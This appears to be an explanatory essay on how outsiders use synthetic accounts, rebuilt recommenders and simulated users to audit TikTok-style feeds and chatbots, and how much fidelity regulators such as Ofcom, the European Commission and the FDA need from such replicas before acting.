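# Simulated replicas of deployed AI systems as evidence for regulators

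## What a simulated replica is and which parts of it are real

A simulated replica of a deployed AI system is a stand-in that people study when they cannot study the system itself. The deployed system is the video feed, chatbot or software agent that real users interact with, including its current model, settings, data and surrounding software. A replica replaces some or all of these parts, or the users, with imitations. Academics, charities and journalists use replicas, and they often want their findings to influence a regulator, such as Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. Their argument then tends to depend on how closely the replica resembles the deployed system.

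A dispute from August 2025 is typical. *Pervasive-by-design* (Molly Rose Foundation, 2025) used TikTok and Instagram accounts that presented their owner as a 15-year-old British girl. The researchers first looked through hashtags often attached to posts about suicide, self-harm and depression, which also signalled the accounts' interests to the platforms' algorithms. Then, in May and June 2025, they watched several hundred recommended short videos in a row and judged nearly all of them likely to be harmful, particularly to someone who sees a lot of them. *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* (Galvin, 2025) reported the companies' replies. Meta, which owns Instagram, called the method "limited", and TikTok's spokesperson said the findings "don't reflect the real experience of people on our platform".

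TikTok had made this objection before. In 2022 it said the activity of a campaign group's test accounts "does not reflect genuine behaviour", as reported in The Independent's *TikTok ‘pushing harmful content into teenagers’ feeds’, study says*. It gave RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, much the same answer, reported in *TikTok defends safety policies amid 'toxic' algorithm claims*. In the 2025 case the spokesperson added that the charity, the Molly Rose Foundation, admits the point, which is partly true. The foundation wrote that it had not tried to mimic how teenagers use the apps and did not claim to show what a typical child with these interests would see, but it maintained that it had accurately recorded what the recommendation engines served.

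Both sides can be right, because the algorithm was TikTok's own, running live, but the girl was invented. How much it matters that she was invented depends on what someone wants to conclude from the videos.

### Why outsiders work with stand-ins

The companies could settle many of these disputes themselves. A platform can run an A/B test, in which it splits its users at random, changes the ranking for one group, and compares what each group then sees. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes a randomised experiment on several million users that Twitter published in 2021. Outsiders cannot run such a test because they cannot alter the live ranking or read the logs of what each person saw. They also cannot draw a representative sample, because only the company knows who its users are.

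In *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, a study commissioned by Ofcom, Howard, Neudert, Gallacher and colleagues (2023) wrote that all external research into recommenders has blind spots and relies on assumptions. They also thought that the academic literature might be two to five years behind the platforms' internal findings. AlgorithmWatch thinks few of the companies are credible enough to be taken at their word. Chatbots and agents pose a similar problem. Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot, but people outside the company usually can't see other users' conversations or the exact instructions the model was given.

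More access would help, and some regulators have legal powers to demand it, but it would not make replicas redundant. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) lists six ways to audit a platform: reading its code, surveying users, scraping pages, querying a data interface provided by the platform, impersonating users, and recruiting real users to record what they see. Only impersonation involves a replica. Reading the code has limits because codebases are huge, individual engineers rarely understand the whole, and the effects on users are hard to see from the code alone. A regulator who has all the code may still need to run it, often on a stand-in.

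Recruiting real users avoids the need to imitate them, and for many questions it is the better choice. But it has an important limit in child safety, because researchers can't ask a real 13-year-old to linger on self-harm videos for two hours to find out what the system shows next.

### The parts of a deployed system

To judge a replica, it helps to divide the deployed system into five parts. The first is the *model*, the trained component that makes predictions or writes text. The second is the company's own *rules*, such as a feed's ranking formula and moderation filters, or a chatbot's system instructions (text the company places before each conversation to steer the model). The third is what the system works with, which is *content* for a feed and *tools*, such as an email account or a database, for an agent. The fourth is the *users*. The fifth is *feedback over time*, because what people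 do today changes what the system gives them tomorrow.

The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a platform may run several algorithms at once, and that YouTube, for example, uses one to help moderate videos and another to recommend them. People tend to refer to these collectively as "the algorithm", but a replica of only the recommender leaves out the filter that determines which videos the recommender can choose from.

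Many replicas imitate feeds. According to Howard and colleagues, most large recommenders follow the same basic steps. The system starts with everything available and removes whatever breaks the platform's content rules. It then picks candidates that the user may like from what remains, ranks them by predicted interest, and reorders the list slightly, for instance so that near-identical clips do not appear in a row. To guess what a user may like, a system can look at what similar people enjoyed (collaborative filtering) or at the features of what the user has already enjoyed (content-based recommendation). Most platforms mix the two.

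The ranking step is unusually visible at X, formerly Twitter, which released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026. X gathers posts both from accounts that the user follows and from the wider platform. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) notes that the ranking relies on these estimates in place of features that engineers designed by hand. The final score is a weighted combination of the estimates, which for two kinds of engagement would look like this:

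score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply)

Changing a single weight can change which post ranks first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With a weight of 1 for likes and 10 for replies, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.35, so B ranks first. If the weight for replies is 2 instead, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.11, so A ranks first. An outsider who had a perfect copy of the model but guessed 2 when the real weight was 10 would put the two posts in the wrong order.

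A recommender adapts to behaviour at two speeds. A user's latest actions feed into the next prediction, so a feed can shift within minutes while the model itself stays the same. More slowly, the company retrains the model on the behaviour of all users. Some signals are deliberate, such as a like or a tap on "not interested", while others are by-products of using the app, above all the time that someone spends on a video. Both kinds create a feedback loop, because a user's response to one set of videos affects which videos the app offers next. AlgorithmWatch concludes that nobody can run exactly the same experiment on a recommender twice.

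The loop also makes TikTok's objection substantive, because a test account's behavior partly determines the feed that the researcher then records.

### Four kinds of replica

*Synthetic accounts*, often called sock puppets, are accounts on the live platform that a researcher's program runs in place of a person. Some researchers run them by hand, which raises the same questions about evidence. The model, the ranking and the videos are the platform's own, but the account holder is invented, which is why the Ada Lovelace Institute calls sock puppets "at best a proxy" for what an individual does and sees. Researchers also have to invent the account holder's behaviour. In the investigation behind the Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page from late 2026, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on TikTok and then simulated worsening body anxiety, so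 they had to decide what series of actions in the app would represent it. The recommender may also work differently in the phone app, which most people use, than in a computer's browser, where bots are far easier to run.

A *rebuilt recommender* reverses the arrangement. The algorithm is an imitation, while the posts and the recorded behaviour may be genuine. Outsiders build their own ranking system from published code, data donation (real users voluntarily handing over records of what a platform showed them and what they did), or both. Its main advantage is that researchers can change a weight and rank the same posts again, which they cannot do with synthetic accounts. Published material can make the copy more accurate. In May 2026, X (2026) added a pre-trained model and a program that runs retrieval and ranking from end to end, but anyone running it outside X still lacks the live stream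 of posts and the histories of X's users.

*Simulated populations* imitate the users and usually the platform as well. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals follow stated rules ("share a post if two friends have shared it"), and the researcher observes the results of their interactions. A language-model simulation is an agent-based model in which large language models play the individuals. Researchers use simulated populations to study collective outcomes that they couldn't observe from a single account, such as whether a ranking rule drives political camps apart. Howard and colleagues describe companies that also use this method, experimenting on emulations of their own platforms with bots in place of users. The platform half of such a simulation may be much closer to the real platform than an outsider could make it.

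*Copies of chatbots and agents in test environments*, commonly called sandboxes, often use the real model, which the researcher reaches through the developer's paid interface. The model's surroundings are simulated, with a made-up customer, an inbox of invented emails or a payment tool that moves no money. The system instructions may or may not match the real ones, because the researcher may know them, guess them or write new ones. A model with new instructions is not quite the product that the public uses.

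| Replica | Model and rules | Content or tools | Users | Feedback over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic accounts | Real | Real | Imitation account holder among real users | Real response to imitation behaviour |
| Rebuilt recommender | Imitation, sometimes with published parts | Often real, from records | Real records or imitation | Often missing, because the records are fixed |
| Simulated population | Usually imitation | Usually imitation | Imitation | Imitation |
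| Chatbot or agent in a test environment | Often the real model; instructions real, guessed or new | Imitation | Usually imitation | Usually short, or absent |

Ranking the rows by their number of real cells would be a mistake. One imitation part can invalidate a result that depends on it, and a replica made almost entirely of imitations can be good enough for a modest claim.

### Fidelity, the validity gap and the target quantity

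Fidelity is how closely a replica matches the deployed system on the quantity that matters for the claim. The same replica can therefore have high fidelity for one claim and low fidelity for another, just as a map of the London Underground works well for planning train changes but not for measuring distances.

A study's target quantity is the exact number or comparison it is meant to estimate, for a stated population and period. For the Molly Rose Foundation's TikTok accounts, one candidate is the share of consecutive For You videos in May and June 2025 that met the charity's definition of likely harm, on an account that was in the name of a 15-year-old British girl and had already engaged with such material. Another is the same share among all the videos that real 15-year-old British girls watched in those months. The target quantity should also specify the definition of harm. The charity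 counted both posts that promote suicide or describe methods and themes of intense hopelessness that become risky in large volumes, so a narrower definition would produce a different quantity.

Much of the dispute arises because the charity and TikTok were discussing different quantities. The charity measured recommendations to its own accounts, and TikTok replied about recommendations to real people. The charity invited that reply by writing in its summary about what the platforms recommend "to teens". Applying the findings to teens requires assuming that some real teenagers behave roughly as the accounts did. That seems likely, but the videos alone cannot establish it or show how many such teenagers there are. A claim about prevalence requires much more of a replica than a claim about a missing safeguard does.

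The validity gap is the difference between what is true of the replica and what is true of the deployed system. For a target quantity that is a single number, it is a subtraction:

validity gap = value in the replica − value in the deployed system

In an invented example, 40% of the videos on the test accounts are harmful, but the true figure for the population in question is 25%, a gap of 15 percentage points. Adding a thousand accounts with the same unrealistic habits would make the 40% estimate more precise but would not reduce the gap. Outsiders usually can't calculate this gap because they don't know the true figure, which is why they built a replica in the first place.

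### Four questions about a replica study

Engineers who build simulations separate verification from validation. *Verification* means checking whether the software works as intended. For example, a researcher might read an account's log to confirm that it watched every dieting video to the end, as its script required. *Validation* means checking whether the replica matches the world. Here the researcher might compare that habit with viewing records donated by real teenagers. An account can follow its script exactly and still behave unlike any real teenager.

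Social scientists draw a related distinction about a study's conclusions. A conclusion has *internal validity* if the factor the researcher changed caused the observed difference. For example, if many pairs of accounts start at the same moment with the same script and differ only in stated age, a lasting difference between the feeds that repeats across pairs probably comes from age. The conclusion has *external validity* if it also holds outside the study, so that the same difference between age groups would appear among real people on their own phones.

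TikTok's objection concerns validation and external validity. It does not address whether the accounts worked as their operators intended or whether the recommender served those videos to them. If TikTok had replied that an adult had previously used the same phone and that the old history had influenced the new feed, it would have been challenging internal validity. Records of real teenagers' habits would not have answered that challenge, and the charity would have had to produce its device logs or run the accounts again on clean phones.

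## How much fidelity a decision needs

The fidelity a replica needs depends on what someone wants to claim with it and what a regulator might do as a result, so the first task is to write both down. "TikTok is unsafe for teenagers" is too vague, since no measurement could settle it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem when medical device manufacturers submit computer simulations as evidence. In the FDA webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, Pathmanathan (2024) gave "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. The FDA also wants the question to be about the real world, not the model.

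For a replica of a feed, it is usually enough to state in one sentence what the app does, to which users and in what period, and what step the regulator should therefore take.

### Four kinds of claim

Most claims about a deployed system fall into four categories. An *existence* claim is that something can happen. A *prevalence* claim is that it happens to a certain share of users. A *contrast* claim is that the system treats one group or type of content differently from another. A *forecast* is a claim that a change to the system would have a certain effect.

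In a hypothetical study, a charity sets up 60 synthetic accounts on a video app, each with its owner's age given as 15. A program watches every video about sadness to the end and swipes past everything else after two seconds. It never likes, comments or searches. Within two hours, 45 of the accounts have received a "run", which the charity defines as at least ten videos about sadness in a row.

The study shows that the app can serve a run to an account with a stated age of 15. One account with a complete screen recording would nearly be enough to show this, and the other 44 make a fluke unlikely. There is little left to validate because the ranking, the filters and the videos were all the app's own. The charity still has to show that it labelled the videos sensibly, that the phones carried no old history, and that a person might plausibly behave as the program did. If the program had watched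 for forty hours without a break, the run might be one that no human user would ever see. A study like this also can't show that the app never serves runs. Even if none of the accounts had received one, the app might still have been serving them to teenagers with other habits.

Prevalence is much harder. The charity's 45 out of 60 is 75%, but that is the rate among accounts that follow one script. The share of all 15-year-old users who receive a run is:

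share affected = (share who behave like the accounts × rate among them) + (share who behave differently × rate among them)

The study supplies one of these numbers, the 75%, and only if the accounts imitate real teenagers well. Suppose that 4% of real 15-year-olds on the app behave like the accounts, and that 0.5% of the others receive a run anyway. The share affected is then about 3.5%. If only 1% behave like the accounts, it is about 1.2%. In a country with a million such users, roughly 35,000 teenagers would be affected in the first case and 12,000 in the second.

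The original study can't show a difference between age groups because every account gives the same age. Suppose the charity adds 60 accounts with a stated age of 30 and the same script, and 54 of them (90%) receive a run, 15 percentage points more than for the teenage accounts. That difference may be right even if the script is unrealistic, because subtraction cancels an error that is the same in both rates. If the true rates are 25% for teenagers and 40% for adults, both of the charity's figures are 50 points too high, but the difference is still correct. The errors may not be equal, though. If the true rate for adults is 30% instead, the real difference is 5 points, a third of what the charity reported.

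An extreme script can also hide a difference between the ages. If every account receives a run of sad videos, the test can't show whether the system treats teenagers more gently. The comparison measures only the effect of stated age. Real teenagers watch different things from adults, so it can't show which group sees more sad videos in daily life.

Now suppose the charity argues that the app should stop using watch time to rank videos, and that runs would then become rare. The accounts can't test this forecast because the charity can't change the app's ranking. A rebuilt recommender could rank the videos with and without watch time, but if the charity reused its script, the result would be almost guaranteed. The script shows its interest only through watch time, so a recommender that ignored watch time would have no data on that interest. Real teenagers also like videos, share them and search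 for them. They might do these things more once the app relied on them, and the people who make the videos might adapt too. The charity can't compare its forecast with a real figure until the app makes the change.

### From a request for information to an ordered redesign

A regulator's decisions roughly follow a series of increasingly serious steps, and the EU's case against TikTok has already gone through several of them. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's "addictive design" breaches the DSA* describes the procedure. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 19 February 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and published preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. TikTok may then inspect the file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission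 can end a case by accepting binding commitments, as it did in December 2025 for the part on advertising transparency. If it finds a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of global annual turnover.

| Decision | What a mistake costs | Claim that usually has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | Staff time on both sides | Existence, even if tentative |
| Opening a case | Legal costs, publicity and the regulator's limited staff | Existence, with some reason to think it affects real users |
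| Preliminary findings | Reputation, and pressure to change the product | Existence or contrast, tied to a specific legal duty and supported by other evidence |
| Fine | A large sum, and a precedent | The same facts, more firmly established, and prevalence if the penalty depends on scale |
| Ordered redesign | A changed product for every user, possibly a worse one | The same facts, plus a forecast that the change will help |

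A small calculation shows why weaker evidence is enough for the cheaper decisions. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no harm, and H the cost of doing nothing when the harm is real. Acting is the better bet when the probability that the claim is true is higher than:

C / (C + H)

As an invented example, if H is 20 and an unnecessary request for information costs 1, the request is worthwhile when the claim is more than about 5% likely to be true. If an unnecessary redesign costs 60, the probability has to exceed 75%. Regulators can rarely put numbers on such costs, and the law sets its own standards of proof, but I expect few people would dispute that a redesign should require stronger evidence than a request for information.

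The legal duty also affects which claim the regulator has to prove. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require large platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems diligently and to reduce them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A regulator who says that a platform never examined a particular risk may need only an existence claim and the platform's own risk assessment. To show that a safeguard is ineffective, the regulator needs to know what users see with it switched on, and ideally with it off.

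### How the FDA grades simulations of medical devices

Medical device regulators have a procedure for deciding how much checking a simulation needs. It comes from V&V 40 (verification and validation), a 2018 standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), follows the same approach. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard step by step.

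The manufacturer first defines the *question of interest*, the specific question that the decision depends on. In Pathmanathan's example, the question is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to meet. The manufacturer then defines the *context of use*, which is the simulation's role in answering the question, including what other evidence is used alongside it. In the example, the manufacturer combines the simulation with physical fatigue tests.

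The manufacturer then rates the *model risk*, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk has two parts. *Model influence* is how much the simulation contributes to the decision compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong, from inconvenience for a patient to serious injury or death. A simulation that is the only evidence on a life-threatening question has the highest model risk, and one that supports physical tests has a lower risk.

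The model risk determines the *credibility goals*. The manufacturer breaks the checking into factors, lists possible levels of effort for each, and picks one that suits the risk. For the number of physical samples to test against, the levels from lowest to highest are a single sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. Other factors cover the software, the inputs, the agreement between simulation and test, and how close the tested conditions are to those in the question.

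The FDA's version has nine steps, and the manufacturer judges adequacy twice. Before collecting the evidence, the manufacturer explains why the planned checks would be sufficient if they came out as expected, and the FDA recommends submitting this plan for comment. Afterwards the manufacturer judges again, using the actual results. This order would suit replica studies well, because a charity that states in advance how far its replica may differ from donated viewing records can't relax the limit after seeing the result.

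In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) show that the risk of relying on a single model depends on how it is used. The plates are metal strips that hold broken ribs together, and the model predicts how they bend. In one use, the simulation alone has to show that extra screw holes don't weaken a plate. In the other, it supplements physical tests of plates with new curved shapes. Park and Lee rated the decision consequence as medium in both uses because a wrong decision could lead to injury or another operation. They rated model influence as high where the simulation stood alone and medium where it supplemented tests, so the two uses had different levels of model risk.

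Park and Lee graded 23 factors and, for simplicity, ran the checks for both uses at the stricter level, but they accepted errors of up to 10% for the supplementary use. The model agreed with physical bending tests to within 5%. It also predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%, which is a forecast in the sense used above. Park and Lee did not physically test the modified plates, and they acknowledge that doing so would complement the prediction.

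The scheme makes people state why a given amount of checking is enough, so that others can disagree with a particular rating. It does not produce a pass mark. Park and Lee used professional judgement to choose the levels, and they examined only one test condition, which earns the lowest grade for that factor. The FDA's guidance likewise leaves open how much credibility a submission needs.

Pathmanathan adds a useful consideration, which is how far the prediction lies from the threshold for the decision. Suppose a regulator would act if more than 5% of a group's videos were harmful. If a replica gives 40%, it could overstate the truth by 30 points and the decision would be the same. If it gives 8%, an overstatement of 4 points would reverse the decision. For a finding above a threshold, then:

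largest tolerable overstatement = replica's estimate − decision threshold

A crude replica can therefore be good enough when the result is nowhere near the line.

The guidance covers models built on physics or other known mechanisms, and excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. It would not cover a rebuilt recommender, and no equations describe teenagers' behavior as well as equations describe how metal bends. However, Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) describes draft FDA guidance that applies the same grading, by model influence and decision consequence, to AI models in drug submissions.

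### Virtual testing of automated vehicles

Makers of self-driving cars also need simulation, because some tests are too dangerous or too slow to run on roads. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) that showing a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving.

EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles already provide for criteria to assess a manufacturer's results from "virtual toolchains", the linked programs that simulate the car, its sensors and the traffic. These rules are in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, whose current consolidated version dates from March 2026. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, published by the Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has an annex of principles for judging the credibility of such toolchains.

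On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). They must also combine virtual tests with track tests and driving on real roads, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a register of vehicle rules. The results go into a safety case, a structured set of claims with the arguments and evidence for each, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting after the cars are on the road.

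The drafting papers address the problem that a simulator may be reliable only under some conditions, which also applies to replicas of feeds. In June 2026, a proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have required manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations. In April, a European Commission proposal in the same register said that virtual tests to confirm a safety case should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. The equivalent for a synthetic account would be a statement such as "checked against donated records from users aged 16 to 18 in Germany, on the Android app". A claim about 13-year-olds in France would be outside that scope until someone checked it.

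Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates *false confidence* if it is less demanding than reality and misses failures that occur on the road, and *false alarms* if it produces failures that never occur there. A charity that wants to prove harm needs only one real case, so it should worry most about false alarms. False confidence is the greater danger when a company uses a simulation to argue that its product is safe, because the company has to cover everything that might go wrong.

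The survey also suggests that the vehicle field has not solved the problem. Of the 235 studies it mapped, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used more than one of the relevant kinds of measure, which cover what the sensors detect, how the software drives, how the car moves and whether the outcome is safe. Even those 61 did not necessarily show which mismatch would change a test's verdict. A simulated street can look almost identical to the real one and still make the car brake at the wrong moment. Likewise, a synthetic account can have a convincing profile and age but the wrong viewing habits.

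### Two replica studies graded the same way

The medical-device scheme works for replicas if the ratings are treated as arguments that others can challenge. The illustrative ratings below cover the charity's 60 accounts, which a regulator might use to open a case, and a rebuilt recommender, which the regulator might use to order the app to stop ranking by watch time.

| Step | Synthetic accounts, to open a case | Rebuilt recommender, to order a redesign |
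|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Can the app serve runs of sad videos to an account with a stated age of 15? | Would ranking without watch time at least halve the number of 15-year-olds who receive runs? |
| Context of use | One reason among several, beside complaints and the company's risk assessment | The main evidence for the size of the effect |
| Model influence | Medium | High |
| Decision consequence | Low to medium, because the company can answer before any penalty | High, because the order changes the feed for everyone |
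| Credibility goals | Complete recordings, clean phones, repeated runs, independent labelling, a plausible script | Real behavioural data, tests against known results, a range of assumptions about how users adapt |

For the accounts, the charity should focus on verification and on showing that its script is plausible. It does not need to know how many teenagers behave as the script describes, since the regulator can ask the company once the case is open. Requiring a representative sample at this stage would be a mistake, because usually only those under investigation could supply one.

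The rebuilt recommender needs much more fidelity. It should pass a known-answer test by reproducing a result that was measured on the deployed system and that the builders did not use. A platform's own experiments are the obvious source of such results. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users. The company withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If a regulator obtained the viewing data for that group and for everyone else, it could test whether a rebuilt recommender predicts the difference. An accurate prediction would support a forecast about ranking more strongly than any resemblance between the two systems' code, though it would still concern a different change from the one the regulator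 wanted to order.

The regulator could also reduce the model influence by ordering a limited trial, measuring the result on real users, and extending the redesign only if runs became rarer. It would then need the replica only to justify the trial, because the trial's results would justify the full change. This resembles the monitoring that the UN requires of vehicle makers. The forecast would need less fidelity because a mistake would come to light early and affect fewer people.

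### Who holds the real product

The comparison with devices and cars is limited because, in those regimes, the company that submits the simulation usually holds the real product and can test against it. Park and Lee could bend a metal plate in a machine, and a car maker can drive the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator. An outsider with a replica of a feed can't easily run such a test, because the company holds nearly everything that could show whether the replica is accurate.

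Viceconti and colleagues state that validation is impossible without comparison data. An outsider can verify the software, vary the assumptions and explain why the design is plausible, but cannot measure the validity gap by doing so. Donated viewing records can supply part of the comparison data for synthetic accounts. For a forecast from a rebuilt recommender, the outsider may have no comparison data unless the company has published an experiment or a regulator can obtain one.

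Simulations in the car industry also suffer from missing data, so the difference is one of degree. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to assessing credibility and finds that they rely largely on what the model's supplier reports about itself. Reference data for whole assemblies of models are often unavailable, especially when suppliers and manufacturers can't share test results. But a vehicle regulator can refuse approval until the manufacturer produces better evidence, which gives the manufacturer a reason to produce it. A platform already operating gains nothing by helping a critic validate a replica.

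A feed also keeps changing after it is tested, unlike a rib plate. Six months later, it may have a new model, new weights and new videos. Even a successful validation must therefore be dated, and a regulator who relies on it months later has to ask what the company has changed since.

Even if outsiders can't make the replica much more credible, they can still control model influence, the other half of the FDA's scheme. They can make the decision depend less on the replica by also using internal documents, interviews, donated records or published research. A regulator that can demand documents can do this far more easily than a charity.

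### The evidence behind the Commission's TikTok findings

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists TikTok's risk assessment reports, internal data and documents, and responses to multiple requests for information as evidence for the February 2026 findings. It also lists a review of the scientific research and interviews with experts in several fields, including behavioural addiction. The Commission wrote that the investigation "included" these things, so we can't tell from the list whether investigators also used simulated accounts.

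A replica could hardly have supported several of the findings. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These signs come from the behavior of real users, while a synthetic account opens the app according to a script. The Commission also found screen-time tools easy to dismiss and thought that parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. A tester could count the taps needed to dismiss a reminder, but finding out whether people do dismiss it requires usage data.

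Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The Commission considered that the company needed to change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender. Each remedy depends on a forecast that it would make people use the app less compulsively, which is harder to establish than the weakness of the present tools.

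The Commission issued further preliminary findings in July on the protection of minors. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Molly Rose Foundation had tried to show something similar with its accounts. Martin reports that officials told journalists they had obtained internal documents and data. They had also examined about 20,000 videos, and had consulted specialists in psychology, psychiatry and the design of such systems. One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

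The officials kept their specific test methods secret, saying that platforms could otherwise game them. The public therefore can't tell whether the tests used real or simulated users, or how well any simulated users matched real people. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, writes that the findings closely resemble those of two Amnesty International studies of the feed. The similarity somewhat supports the conclusion, but it does not show that the Commission relied on Amnesty's work or used similar methods.

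Some of the November findings are about how the feed responds to its user. The Commission said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, meant to break up series of similar videos, are ineffective. In principle, synthetic accounts are well suited to testing the first two claims, because a researcher can refresh the feed or tap "not interested" at a chosen moment and record what follows. Measuring how often these controls fail for real users would again require those users' records.

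TikTok's own evidence on dispersion also has a fidelity problem, even though it comes from the real platform. Isola points out that the company's 2025 risk assessment rated the remaining risk as medium based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so even accurate removal figures don't show whether a teenager receives a fifth sad video in a row, which is the question in dispute.

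*EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, rely less on signals such as viewing time, and test its recommender systems regularly. The proceedings have no fixed deadlines, and the Commission says it would rather fix the problem than impose a fine. If TikTok tested the new ranking on real users and the Commission saw the results, nobody would need a replica to find out whether it worked.

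## Synthetic accounts on a live platform

Until a platform shares results of that kind, outsiders who want to observe the real recommender will usually need synthetic accounts. Researchers create the accounts, give them habits, pair each with a control, run them, label the content they receive and compare the results. A choice at any of these steps can change the findings.

### Creating accounts and giving them habits

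Researchers begin by choosing between the phone app and the website. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) that about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, but that earlier audits mostly used the website, which until recently lacked many of the app's features.

Researchers also have to choose whether to reuse accounts. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from Kyrgyzstan, used each account for a single test so that nothing could carry over to the next. But a single-use account is always new, and a recommender may treat a new user differently from someone who has used the app for years.

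The account then needs an interest and a rule for acting on it. Many researchers start with "seeding", in which the account searches for a subject and watches perhaps 25 videos about it before the measurement begins. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* that seeding can determine the result. They ran 68 accounts set up to appear American, and used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to check each video's description and speech against the account's assigned interests. If the video matched, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account skipped it after a second or two.

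One group of 32 accounts began with cooking videos and videos on a polarising subject (the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics). Cooking soon filled most of their feeds, and the polarising subject almost disappeared. Another 32 accounts began with a polarising subject alone. Over 15 days, the eight that began with US politics received a total of 5,117 political videos, while the eight that began with climate change received six videos about the climate.

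Pecher and colleagues interpret this as a neutralising effect on topics prone to misinformation. But the accounts' own likes could also explain it, because even accounts that weren't initially set up to like cooking liked every cooking video they came across. No account liked only climate videos, so the study can't show whether TikTok would have kept showing them to one that did.

TikTok may also fail to pick up an interest that a researcher assigns. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), the researchers trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning videos, then checked about 60 recommendations per account to see whether the feed reflected that leaning. They retrained accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. This check makes a null result easier to interpret, since the platform had evidently registered the difference between the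 accounts. It also limits the claim to accounts whose politics showed in their feeds, which may exclude many real users who watch the same videos.

### Controls, repeats and running time

A control account runs at the same time as the test account and differs from it in one respect. Kaplan and colleagues gave several accounts identical viewing histories, then varied how the accounts behaved. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that began skipping them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "not interested".

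They then ran a similar comparison five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other runs, skipping worked about as well, so a researcher who ran the experiment only once could have reached either conclusion.

Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts start watching the unwanted videos again. After a period of skipping, the videos returned in all five cooking runs but in only two of the betting runs. They returned less often when the accounts had pressed "not interested" instead. Their return only slightly supports the European Commission's preliminary view that the button stops working after a while, because these accounts had also changed their behaviour.

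Researchers must also decide how long to run the accounts, and whether to give each the same number of videos or the same amount of time. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran each account for an hour a day over ten days. Each pair had one account with a stated age of 16 or 17 and one with a stated age of 20 or 21, matched on gender, interest and a German location. The adult fitness account got through 2,341 videos and the teenage one 876, because the adult's videos were much shorter. The adult account therefore received nearly 12 times as many ads (534 against 45), but the share of ads in its feed was only about 4.4 times as high. Other settings, such as how many accounts an account follows and how long each session lasts, can also affect its feed.

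### Labelling and comparing

Pecher and colleagues collected more than 80,000 different videos, far too many to label by hand. Most recent audits therefore use a language model to label videos and check a sample of the labels. Kaplan and colleagues found that their model missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so their figures for cooking are probably too low.

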